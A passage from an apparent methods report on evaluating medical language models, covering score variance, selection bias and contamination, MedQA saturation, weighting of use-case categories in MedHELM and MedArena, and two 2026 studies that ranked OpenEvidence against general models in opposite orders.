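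The size of σ²(template) therefore depends on which templates an evaluator regards as interchangeable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, calls this choice substantive rather than technical. An evaluator who only wants to know how a model performs with the exact prompt in a hospital's software can leave out the template term, but the result then applies only to that prompt.

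Repeated runs reduce only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In an example by Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More runs could not cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

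Setting the temperature to 0 does not replace repeated runs. Suppose a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time at its normal setting. At temperature 0 it gives its more probable answer every time, so its average score on that question rises from 0.6 to 1. If the original probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to make scores steadier.

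A single run can also mislead an evaluator about prompt sensitivity. In *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes* (Harada, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash played a member of the public who falls ill and chose one of ten actions, from resting at home to calling an ambulance. One prompt described the person in a paragraph, and the other listed the same attributes. Harada ran 24 combinations of person and illness three times. The two prompts led to different actions in 0% of combinations in the first round, 8.3% in the second and 45.8% in the third. An evaluator who stopped after the first round would have seen no effect of prompt format.

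Some of those mismatches are ordinary variation, because the model often changed its action when given the same prompt again. The perfect agreement in the first round is therefore odd, and the rounds may not have been fully independent. In an earlier pilot, Harada put both prompts in one batch, where the model could see its earlier answers, and the two prompts agreed on all 40 combinations, so each prompt needs a separate conversation.

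### The variance of a gap between models

A ranking depends on the gaps between models' scores. To apply the four-term formula to a gap, the evaluator can replace each grade with the difference between the two models' grades on the same prompt. Each variance then describes how much the gap changes from case to case or template to template. A template that raises both models' scores equally doesn't change the gap, so the template term reflects only templates that help one model more than the other.

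The MedCalc-Bench results show how large this term can be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet trailed o3 Mini by about 13 points under the two plainest prompting methods and was within about a point of it under the other three. The standard deviation of the gap across the five methods is about 7 points, while the margin of error from sampling 1,000 notes is about 3. But an average over all five would not describe either group of methods. Messing recommends treating a request for reasoning as a separate part of the design and reporting its results separately, rather than averaging over it like a change in wording.

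Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks in which each model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Once he allowed for some harnesses suiting some models better than others, the intervals overlapped for all 16.

For free-text answers, the choice of judge also adds variance that more cases do not remove. In a safety test with 141 items, Messing attributed 44% of the variance to the choice among three model judges and less than 0.5% to the wording of the prompt. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs cut the standard error by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

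### How selection shifts a ranking

All these margins assume that the evaluator drew the cases at random from the pool of interest. Leaving out a particular kind of case biases the scores, and a larger sample does not correct that.

Evaluators build subsets of hard cases to separate models whose scores have bunched near the top. Choosing the cases that one model got wrong puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each miss 200 of 1,000 cases, including 120 that both miss. On the 200 cases that model 1 missed, model 1 scores 0% by construction and model 2 scores 40%, although the two are equally accurate overall. Choosing the cases that either model missed would treat them equally, but it would still favor a third model that wasn't used in the selection.

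An evaluator may keep only conversations with one user message, since these are easier to run in every product. This favours models that give a good first reply over models that handle a long exchange well. Suppose model 1 scores 0.60 on single messages and 0.40 on longer conversations, and model 2 scores 0.56 and 0.50. Model 2 leads by 0.53 to 0.50 on a set with equal numbers of each, but model 1 leads on single messages alone. Longer conversations may also reveal different faults. In Yun and colleagues' experiment with leading questions, the effect of the patient's slant roughly doubled when the patient kept pressing the point.

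*Refusals.* How an evaluation handles refusals can change which model ranks first. In the mental-health comparison, dropping ten refusals raised Claude Opus 5's score above those of the two models that had been ahead of it. One of the two 2026 comparisons involving OpenEvidence, which used samples of 500 questions, also dropped refusals. Dropping refusals leaves each model with its own set of cases, so McNemar's test can use only the cases that both models answered. Those cases are unlikely to be a random sample, because models tend to refuse particular kinds of question.

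### Public questions and contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. MedQA has been public since 2020, so developers may have included its questions in training data by accident, for example when copying large parts of the internet.

Suppose a model would get a share a of unseen questions right and has memorised a random share c of the test. Its expected score is

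a + c(1 − a)

A model with a true accuracy of 85% that has memorised 40% of the questions would score 91% and rank above a model with a true accuracy of 88% that has seen none of them. The margin of error would not reveal the problem, because the 91% is a precise estimate of a score inflated by memorisation.

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created an extreme case by training very small models directly on the public test sets of nine of the ten tests in HELM-lite, a short version of Stanford's HELM. One model had 23 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of the smallest models in the clinical studies above. It scored 92.1% on MedQA, while the best model on the public leaderboard in May 2025, GPT-4o, scored 86.3%. The small model scored 0% on the one test left out of its training, a set of science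 questions.

No ordinary developer trains a model this way, and accidental exposure would have a much smaller effect, so the experiment shows how much contamination can distort a score, but not how much it has distorted published scores. Cases that were never public are a better check. If a model's lead on MedQA disappears on similar private questions, memorization may explain the lead, but the comparison is fair only if the private questions are about as hard.

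### MedQA after a perfect score

In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced that its new model, Darwin, had answered every MedQA question in its test correctly. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported this as the first 100% on MedQA. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, the test had 660 questions, about half as many as the 1,273 in the standard test set. The table converts the published percentages into error counts and compares each model with Darwin using the exact McNemar test.

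| Model | Score (%) | Errors in 660 | p against Darwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence Darwin | 100 | 0 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.7 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 5 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1 | 6 | 0.03 |

Holm's correction for three comparisons raises the last p-value to 0.09, so the scores do not establish that Darwin is more accurate than any of the other three, though they do show that all four are very accurate on this kind of question. Because Darwin made no errors, the ordinary formula gives it a margin of error of zero, which cannot be right. A common approximation for a model with no errors on n cases puts the highest plausible error rate at 3/n, here about 0.5%.

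Distinguishing a model with 99.7% accuracy from one with 99.1% would take roughly 2,600 questions if the two models never missed the same question, about twice as many as the standard test set contains. Errors in the answer key would also matter, because if even one of the 660 official answers is wrong, a model can get a perfect score only by giving the same wrong answer.

OpenEvidence's co-founder Daniel Nadler also told Spichak that there was an "obvious data contamination issue" with a study that had tested the company's service on MedQA and HealthBench. If MedQA is contaminated, that weakens Darwin's score and its rivals' as well. The company cautioned that such tests measure a model working alone, while doctors use these tools to support their own judgment. Darwin is a research preview for partner institutions, and the company's service for clinicians runs on other models, including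 Osler, the new default.

OpenEvidence's earlier score of 100%, announced in August 2025, was on a set of questions from an official sample exam for the US medical licence, not on MedQA.

MedQA can still identify models that are well behind the rest, since 85% is now a poor score. It can also reveal faults in an evaluator's set-up. If a model that normally scores 99% drops to 90% under a new template, the likely cause is the answer format or the program that reads the replies. But MedQA can no longer rank the leading models or show that a better template helps them.

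### Repeatability on exam questions and undiagnosed diseases

Even a model with near 100% accuracy may give different reasons or a different list of possible diagnoses each time it is run. Shyr and colleagues built their 2025 framework to measure this variation. They used 518 MedQA exam questions without the answer options, and 90 patient summaries from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whose illness doctors have not been able to identify. The summaries had never been public, so models could not have memorised them.

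Three models, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 1B, answered every case 100 times under each of five prompts, giving 912,000 replies in total. All five prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning but in different styles, such as listing possible diagnoses, working from the mechanism of the disease or updating probabilities as in Bayesian statistics. The temperature was 0.5.

Shyr and colleagues calculated four scores from these replies, each from 0 to 1:

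- *Semantic repeatability* is the average similarity in meaning between replies to the same prompt. A separate model turns each reply into a list of numbers, and the score compares those lists.
- *Internal repeatability* is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next words. It is high when the model strongly favours one word at each step.
- *Semantic reproducibility* averages the lists of numbers for each prompt over its 100 runs and then compares the averages between prompts.
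- *Internal reproducibility* compares the average entropy under different prompts.

For all three models, the scores varied less on the undiagnosed diseases than on the exam questions. GPT-4 had the highest semantic repeatability with the Bayesian prompt on both sets. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had the highest semantic reproducibility on both. The finding that consistency did not track accuracy is based on GPT-4's diagnoses on the exam questions, which physicians had already graded. The one exception was the prompt that asked the model to reason from patterns of symptoms, where internal repeatability was higher for the correct cases.

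Shyr and colleagues suggest that models fall back on generic reasoning when a case is unfamiliar, or that the longer, more detailed summaries leave less room for variation. Their similarity measure may also contribute, because replies that restate the same long, unusual history will have much in common even if they end with different diagnoses.

The paper uses "repeatability" as this report does, and it corresponds to the run term in the variance formula. The paper's "reproducibility" is the opposite of prompt sensitivity and corresponds to the template and case × template terms. Averaging over 100 runs before comparing prompts removes most of the run variation, which many studies of prompt sensitivity leave in. Reproducibility and prompt sensitivity match only loosely here, because the five prompts ask for different kinds of reasoning and a careful doctor might also answer them differently.

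Internal reproducibility is the hardest of the four scores to interpret. It compares only how certain the model is under each prompt, so a model that confidently diagnosed meningitis under one prompt and migraine under another could score close to 1.

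## Use-case categories and the weight each one gets

Even with a large, well-drawn sample, an evaluator has to decide how much each kind of clinical work should count. A use-case category is one such kind, for example diagnosis, treatment choice or documentation. If s(m, k) is model m's average score in category k, its overall score is

overall(m) = sum over all categories k of w(k) × s(m, k)

where the weights w(k) add up to 1.

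Suppose model A scores 90 on diagnosis and 70 on documentation, while model B scores 80 and 85. If diagnosis has weight w and documentation has weight 1 − w, A's overall score is 70 + 20w and B's is 85 − 5w. A leads only if diagnosis has more than 60% of the weight.

| Weight on diagnosis | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74 | 84 |
| 50% | 80 | 82.5 |
| 60% | 82 | 82 |
| 80% | 86 | 81 |

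If one model leads in every category, it leads under any weights, so the choice matters only when different models lead in different categories.

Evaluators often set the weights without meaning to. Suppose a case set has 800 diagnostic cases and 200 documentation cases, and model A scores 10 points higher than model B on diagnosis but 15 points lower on documentation. If the evaluator averages all 1,000 grades, diagnosis gets 80% of the weight and A wins by 5 points. If the evaluator averages the two category scores, each category gets 50% and B wins by 2.5 points.

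### How MedHELM combines its scores

MedHELM starts from an explicit list of clinical tasks. Bedi and colleagues worked with one clinician to organize the tasks named in an earlier review of medical evaluations into a list of 98. They then asked 29 clinicians in 14 specialties to match each subcategory to a category. The clinicians made the intended match 96.7% of the time, and their 107 comments helped expand the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories and five categories. Twenty-six of the 29 worked at Stanford, so the list may describe work at a large academic hospital better than work at a rural clinic.

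The suite covers all 22 subcategories with 35 benchmarks, each a test set with its own metric. Seventeen already existed, and the team adapted five from medical datasets and built 13 from scratch. Fourteen are private, which protects patients' records and keeps the questions out of training data.

Bedi and colleagues summarise the results in two ways. The macro-average is the mean of a model's scores on all 35 benchmarks, each put on a scale from 0 to 1, so every benchmark has the same weight regardless of its number of cases. The win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons with other models, across all benchmarks, that a model wins, and a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.3. Among nine models from early 2025 or earlier, DeepSeek R1 had the highest win rate (66%, against 64% for o3-mini), but o3-mini had the highest macro-average (0.77, against 0.75 for DeepSeek R1).

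Weighting every benchmark equally gives more weight to categories with more benchmarks. The last column of the table shows each category's weight multiplied by the score gap between its best and worst models.

| Category | Benchmarks | Weight | Lowest and highest model scores | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 10 | 28.6% | 0.61–0.76 | 0.043 |
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 22.9% | 0.76–0.89 | 0.030 |
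| Clinical note generation | 6 | 17.1% | 0.74–0.85 | 0.019 |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 17.1% | 0.65–0.75 | 0.017 |
| Administration and workflow | 5 | 14.3% | 0.53–0.63 | 0.014 |

Decision support can create a gap between two models' overall scores about three times as large as administration can, because it has twice as many benchmarks and the models' scores on it differ more.

The top-scoring model varies by category. O3-mini led decision support with 0.76 and research assistance with 0.75, while DeepSeek R1 led patient communication with 0.89. The two tied on note generation at 0.85. Llama 3.3 was about level with GPT-4o on patient communication (0.81) but had the lowest score on administration (0.53). Bedi and colleagues attribute o3-mini's high macro-average to the decision-support benchmarks, the most heavily weighted group. O3-mini would probably still lead if every category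 counted for 20%, with about 0.76 against 0.73 to 0.75 for DeepSeek R1, based on the paper's rounded scores and ranges.

Rankings by subcategory rest on less data, since 15 of the 22 subcategories have a single benchmark and therefore a single dataset. Bedi and colleagues also calculate the smallest gap between two models that each benchmark would detect 80% of the time. For four of the five administrative benchmarks, that gap is between 0.042 and 0.050. If the errors are independent, the average of all five can detect a gap of about 0.02, which is enough to separate the best models from the worst but not to separate models with similar scores.

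Grading also differs between categories. Most decision-support questions are scored by exact match or a similar rule, but a jury of three models grades free text such as clinical notes. All three jurors (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are also among the nine ranked models. The team checked the jury against clinicians with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement. On 25 answers to medical questions, the jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.63 and the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.52. On 31 clinical notes, the figures were 0.31 and 0.46. The samples are tiny and the intervals very wide, but the results give less reason to trust the jury on notes than on answers to questions.

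### MedArena and the Bradley-Terry ranking

MedHELM's weights follow from its designers' choice of benchmarks. On MedArena, a Stanford website that opened to clinicians in March 2025, the weights depend on what users type. A clinician enters a question, reads replies from two randomly chosen models without seeing their names, and votes for one, a tie or neither. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians on 12 models, collected up to 1 November 2025.

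They ranked the models with the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model a strength. The probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = strength(i) / [strength(i) + strength(j)]

If three models have strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the strongest beats the middle one in 6 of 9 votes and the weakest in 6 of 7. In practice the strengths are unknown, so software finds the values that make the actual votes most probable. The method can therefore rank two models that have rarely been compared directly, as long as both have been compared with some of the same models. The published ratings use a logarithmic scale on which an average model scores near 1,000.

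Each model gets a single strength rating for all questions. If a model is good at diagnosis and poor at documentation, its rating falls between the two, at a point that depends on how many questions of each kind the clinicians happened to ask.

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came first with a rating of 1128, and GPT-4o had 1103, with 95% intervals of about 30 to 45 points either way. Wu and colleagues place Gemini 2.5 Pro between the two but omit it from the main table because it had too few votes. In April 2025, after about 1,200 votes, Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025) ranked GPT-4o second and Gemini 2.5 Pro third, so fewer than 400 more votes were enough to reverse their order.

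Five models appear in both MedArena and MedHELM, although the two projects used different versions of GPT-4o.

| Model | MedHELM win rate | Rank | MedArena rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 64% | 1 | 992 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 2 | 865 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 3 | 1103 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42% | 4 | 1007 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 5 | 989 | 4 |

The Spearman correlation between the two orders is −0.1, so neither ranking helps predict the other. The mix of work is only one possible reason, since MedArena records which reply a clinician preferred, while MedHELM grades replies against an answer key or a rubric. The MedArena ratings of Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 are also too close to rank those three reliably.

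Clinicians' votes depend partly on presentation. Wu and colleagues added reply length, headings, lists, bold text and citations to the Bradley-Terry model. Replies with more bold text won more votes, and replies with more lists won fewer. After this correction, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first place to third, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. It lost 46 points, while GPT-4o lost 9. Wu and colleagues still describe the ranking as stable because the ratings before and after the correction correlated at 0.96. As on MedCalc-Bench, the model in first place can change even when the correlation across the whole list is high. The intervals overlap too much to establish the order from the votes, with or without the correction.

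Whether to correct the ranking for formatting depends on its purpose. A doctor with two minutes between patients may be better served by a reply with the key dose in bold, so the correction would leave out part of what makes the reply useful. If the aim is to compare medical content, the uncorrected ranking rewards formatting that a developer could quickly change. Neither version measures correctness, and Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians may prefer a persuasive wrong answer.

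The voters' reasons also varied with the kind of work. Only 153 votes came with a reason. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Depth and detail made up 75% of the reasons for documentation questions, while presentation and clarity made up 60% for patient communication. These percentages rest on few votes, but they suggest that a single quality score combines different standards as well as different tasks.

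### Can 1,571 votes support a ranking for each category?

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini sort the queries into six use-case categories, and they did not report checking its labels against a clinician's. About a third of the queries asked for medical knowledge or evidence, the kind of recall that MedQA tests. Another third concerned treatment and guidelines, and about a fifth concerned clinical cases and diagnosis. The rest were about patient communication, documentation and miscellaneous questions.

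The next table shows how thinly the votes would spread within a category. It assumes that all 12 models appeared equally often and that the votes are independent. The second assumption is generous because some clinicians voted many times.

| Category's share of queries | Votes | Votes per model | Votes per pair of models | Margin on a model's win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | 1,571 | 262 | 24 | 6 |
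| One third | 524 | 87 | 8 | 10 |
| One fifth | 314 | 52 | 5 | 14 |
| 5% | 79 | 13 | 1 | 27 |

If clinicians prefer one model to another 60% of the time, an evaluator needs about 190 direct votes between the two to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the evaluator needs about 780. Bradley-Terry requires fewer direct votes because it also uses indirect comparisons, but five to eight votes per pair are still too few to rank 12 models. The votes could at most separate the strongest models from the weakest in the larger categories, and they could not support any ranking in the smallest.

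Wu and colleagues do not publish rankings by use case, but they name the model with the highest win rate in each medical specialty. In neurology, that was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 8 of its 13 comparisons (exact 95% interval for the win rate, 32% to 86%). The highest of several such rates also tends to be inflated by chance.

### What clinicians ask OpenEvidence

A far larger record of clinicians' questions appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. Patel and colleagues studied about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026) reports that the breakdown by purpose is based on 38.8 million of those questions. A language model sorted them, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Among physicians' questions, 33.1% concerned treatment and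 management, 14.1% drug information and 13.9% diagnosis.

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and Jeannot (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence* that the publisher of *JAMA* licenses content to the company. The study did not measure whether the answers were right, so the company had no accuracy score to inflate. But OpenEvidence benefits from evidence that doctors rely on its product for clinical decisions, and outsiders would need its logs to check the sorting. The growth figures serve the company's interest more obviously than the ratio of treatment to diagnosis does.

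Common tests cover a different mix. Bedi and colleagues cite a review in which about 64% of evaluations of medical language models dealt only with licensing exams and diagnostic tasks, and about 5% used real patient records. Exams also cover treatment, so Jeannot goes a little too far in concluding that the reliability of these tools for choosing a treatment or a dose remains largely unknown. MedHELM's HeadQA benchmark, for example, includes a question about which drug to give a boy with parasite eggs in his stools. But the question lists four drugs to choose from, while a doctor who consults OpenEvidence has to ask an open question about a particular patient. Going by the benchmarks' descriptions, only one of MedHELM's 35, MTSamples, has the model write a treatment plan, and it carries 3% of the macro-average.

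The best models are nearly tied on exam questions, so weighting those questions heavily also hides differences elsewhere. If two models tie on the exams and differ by five points on everything else, giving the exams 40% of the weight shrinks the overall gap to three points. One of the two 2026 comparisons involving OpenEvidence took some of its cases from MedQA.

The OpenEvidence figures do not describe all medical use of AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians, more than 80% of whom used AI at work, mostly for documentation and summaries. If physicians write notes with one product and look up drugs in another, each product's records will show a different mix of uses. MedArena's mix also differs from OpenEvidence's. Its treatment category, which includes dosing, accounts for a third of the total, while the closest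 OpenEvidence figure is 47%, for treatment and drug information combined. Diagnosis makes up about 20% on MedArena and 14% on OpenEvidence.

### Weighting by use, by harm, or not at all

Weighting categories by frequency of use makes the overall score an estimate of the average quality of the answers users will get. A hospital that must buy one product for all its staff could reasonably want that estimate, and it can take the weights from its own logs. Logs from other hospitals may not match its own use, and any log reflects what the current tools do well, because people stop asking for things a tool does badly. Frequency weights also give rare, dangerous questions almost no influence on the score.

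Weighting by harm is meant to correct for this. The evaluator multiplies each category's share of use by a judgment of how bad an error would be, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the scores of models A and B from the start of this section are percentages of correct answers, and that 20 of every 100 queries are diagnostic and 80 concern documentation. Model A makes 2 diagnostic errors and 24 documentation errors, while B makes 4 and 12. Choosing A means 2 fewer wrong diagnoses but 12 more faulty documents, so A is better only if a wrong diagnosis does more than six times as much harm as a faulty document.

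Nobody has measured that ratio, and it will vary. A discharge note that leaves out a blood thinner can kill a patient, while a doctor may dismiss a poor list of possible diagnoses at a glance. Harm also depends on whether the reader can spot the error. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), between 35% and 88% of physicians' questions to OpenEvidence, depending on specialty, fell outside the physician's own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Jeannot argues that clinicians therefore often consult AI where they are least able to check it. An evaluator could give such questions extra weight, but how much would be a judgment, like the points in HealthBench's rubrics.

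A weighted average lets strength in one category make up for weakness in another, so high scores for writing letters can offset dangerous dosing advice. Requiring a minimum score in each high-risk category prevents this, and evaluators may find it easier to agree on a minimum than on how much worse one harm is than another.

The remaining option is to publish the category scores with no overall score. This suits a hospital that wants a model only for clinical notes, or one that can use different models for different work. The rankings are less reliable, though, because each category has fewer cases than the whole set, and five rankings are more likely than one to produce a false winner by chance. Stratified sampling, which draws a planned number of cases from each category, helps with the first problem. Readers may still average the category scores themselves, and a plain average is also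 a weighting choice because it counts every category equally.

An evaluator who publishes an overall score can also publish the category scores, the weights, and the weight at which the top-ranked model changes. For models A and B, that is a 60% weight on diagnosis. With these figures, readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the ranking without running any model. Bedi and colleagues estimate that running and grading all nine models on MedHELM costs up to $11,739.

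## Two 2026 comparisons that reached opposite rankings

In June 2026, two research groups published comparisons of OpenEvidence with the leading general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Physicians in one study scored OpenEvidence below all three models, and physicians in the other preferred it to all three. Both groups used questions that clinicians had asked at work, hid the systems' names from the graders, and ran the general models at temperature 0 with web search on.

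OpenEvidence searches medical literature and writes its answer from what it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), it gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 24% of the questions, compared with 2% to 10% for the general models of that time. The graders could recognise each system by the layout of its answers.

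### General models ahead: the *Nature Medicine* study

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, posted the first version of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* on 1 December 2025. *Nature Medicine* published a heavily revised version on 12 June 2026, along with the reviewers' comments and the team's replies. This *Peer Review File* is separate from the one for the ChatGPT Health study.

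The revised study has three parts:

- 500 questions drawn at random from MedQA
- 500 HealthBench conversations with a single user message, which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded by majority vote
- 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's internal version of GPT, which 12 US clinicians graded.

The same three general models answered the questions, as did OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. For the real queries, the team added Google AI Overview, the summary that appears above Google's search results. The general models did best on all three parts. Vishwanath and colleagues treat the real queries as their main evidence, because OpenAI built HealthBench and both public tests may have been in the models' training data.

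Three clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

| System | Mean score | Refusals per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1 to 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1 to 3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1 to 3 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19 |

The systems refused 32 of the 600 requests, and the team left those out of the averages. Scoring each refusal as 1, the lowest mark, would lower UpToDate's mean from 3.17 to about 2.76 and Google AI Overview's from 3.27 to about 3.13. OpenEvidence would then rank above Google AI Overview, but both clinical tools would still score well below the general models.

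The refusals also limited the paired tests to the 74 questions that every system answered. UpToDate probably declined the questions that suited it least, so this subset may slightly favour the clinical tools.

The three clinicians who graded an answer often disagreed about it. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, was only 0.10 to 0.20. Between 89% and 95% of pairs of scores were within one point of each other, but this is weak evidence of agreement because, when most scores are 3 or 4, two people scoring at random would also be within one point most of the time.

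The clinicians agreed much better on the order of the systems. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings and has a maximum of 1, was 0.65, and all 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Each clinician graded about 25 answers from each system, which averaged out much of the random disagreement. Averaging does not remove a preference that all 12 share, such as one for a certain layout.

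Layout may have mattered, because OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with a mean of 2.84. Its correctness was comparable to the general models', and Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. If the overall score is the unweighted mean of the four criteria, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three. A clarity score of 3.37 would then have narrowed its gap with Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.28 to about 0.15.

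The graders' written notes on low-scoring answers only partly support that reading. OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers, but also 12 of the 33 about missing safety-critical information and 15 of the 55 about incomplete content. It received only 4 of the 20 about factual errors. These counts are rough because the notes were optional and the team sorted them into categories afterwards. They suggest that OpenEvidence's answers left things out as well as being hard to follow.

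The study found no significant difference between systems in harmful content (Cochran's Q = 4.00) or invented facts (Q = 5.00). With six systems, Q is 5.00 when graders flag answers to just one question, and 4.00 when they flag two answers, from different systems, to different questions. If the counts were that small, the test had almost no chance of finding a difference.

### What a reviewer asked for and what the authors supplied

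The first version of the study had no human graders, and GPT-4.1 alone graded the HealthBench answers. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had built the test, the judge and one of the top-scoring models. The reviewer also wrote that nobody could replicate the study from its methods section, and listed what was missing.

| Request | What the authors supplied |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt templates, including system messages | The prompts, in the extended data. The clinical tools' own system prompts are proprietary |
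| Sampling procedure and random seeds | Random samples with seed 62 |
| Temperature, top-p, token limits and retries | Temperature 0, a fixed seed and search switched on |
| How the team used the clinical tools' interfaces | Manual entry in a browser, with the months of access |
| Any limits on the length or format of answers | None. The authors declined to equalise length or format |
| Agreement between the automated graders | A description of the three-model panel and agreement figures for the clinicians, but none for the panel |

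The reply only partly answers the third row because it omits token limits, top-p and the number of retries. The authors refused to equalise length and format, saying that both are part of what a clinician gets from each product.

For the revised version, the team replaced GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with newer models, which it ran in February 2026. It also queried both clinical tools again that month for the real queries, but according to the replies, the tools' answers on MedQA and HealthBench still dated from September to November 2025. The age difference therefore puts the clinical tools at a disadvantage on the public tests, but not on the real queries, which are the main evidence.

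The 100 real queries remain unpublished, so another team cannot repeat the part of the study that the authors treat as their main evidence.

### OpenEvidence ahead: the Real-POCQi study

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, built a test set called Real-POCQi from questions that US physicians had sent to OpenEvidence. They worked in four steps:

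1. They took queries from one week in June 2026 and removed follow-up questions, queries not in English, and requests for translation, documentation or summaries. They then sampled 100 queries from each of 36 specialties, half with information about a patient and half without.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 lightly reworded each query to remove identifying details.
3. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence answered through their APIs, the interfaces that let software send questions directly.
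4. Physicians saw a question from their own specialty with two unnamed answers side by side. They said which was better, and by how much, on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

In all, 149 physicians in 36 states completed the survey, and the final set has 620 questions and 1,156 comparisons. Many of the questions are short requests for a fact, such as the size at which a lung nodule counts as a mass.

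The main measure is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

Physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two equal in the rest, which gives a win difference of 30.3 points. Feng and colleagues averaged each system's win differences against the other three. OpenEvidence's averages on the five criteria ranged from 25 points for accuracy to 39 for source quality, and no other system had a clearly positive average on any criterion. The table shows accuracy under several versions of the analysis.

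| Analysis | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, text only | 24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Text with citations | 35.7 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −9.3 |
| Counting only "much better" as a win | 9.6 | −12.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Graders with an OpenEvidence account | 33.8 | −21.4 | −5.8 | −4.4 |
| Graders without an account | 22.6 | −16.2 | −3.6 | −4.6 |
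| HealthBench questions | 14.1 | −8.0 | −9.1 | −2.9 |

OpenEvidence leads in every row. Its lead shrinks by more than half when only "much better" ratings count, which means many of its wins were narrow. A physician may prefer one of two correct answers, so a win difference of 25 points does not mean that 25% more of its answers were right.

OpenEvidence's lead on source quality is harder to interpret. It was the system's widest lead in the main analysis, although the physicians there saw no citations and had to judge the sources from what the text said about them. Physicians who saw the citations gave it a wider lead, 59 points. But citations can reveal which system wrote an answer, so Feng and colleagues made that analysis secondary.

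Answer length also affected the results. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Its win difference on accuracy was −23.2 when its answer was shorter and +2.1 when it was longer. The general models received each question with little further instruction, so a template that asked for a fuller answer might have helped GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was still +17.2 when its answer was shorter, so length does not account for its lead.

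These graders did not agree closely either, with a weighted kappa between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the criteria and 0.09 on verifiability. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. The comparison of graders with and without accounts shows that familiarity with the product raised its score, but not by enough to produce the lead. It cannot show whether the physicians who ignored the email would have judged differently.

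### The companies' objections

Spichak reports that OpenEvidence sent the editors a letter demanding a public apology and the retraction of the *Nature Medicine* study. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* describes the company's attack on social media. The company's two main complaints were about the public tests and the authors' interests.

The first was contamination of MedQA and HealthBench, which the reviewers had also raised. Contamination could not have affected the 100 real queries, because they had never been public. The paper also noted that developers of clinical tools advertise MedQA-style results themselves, as OpenEvidence did again in September.

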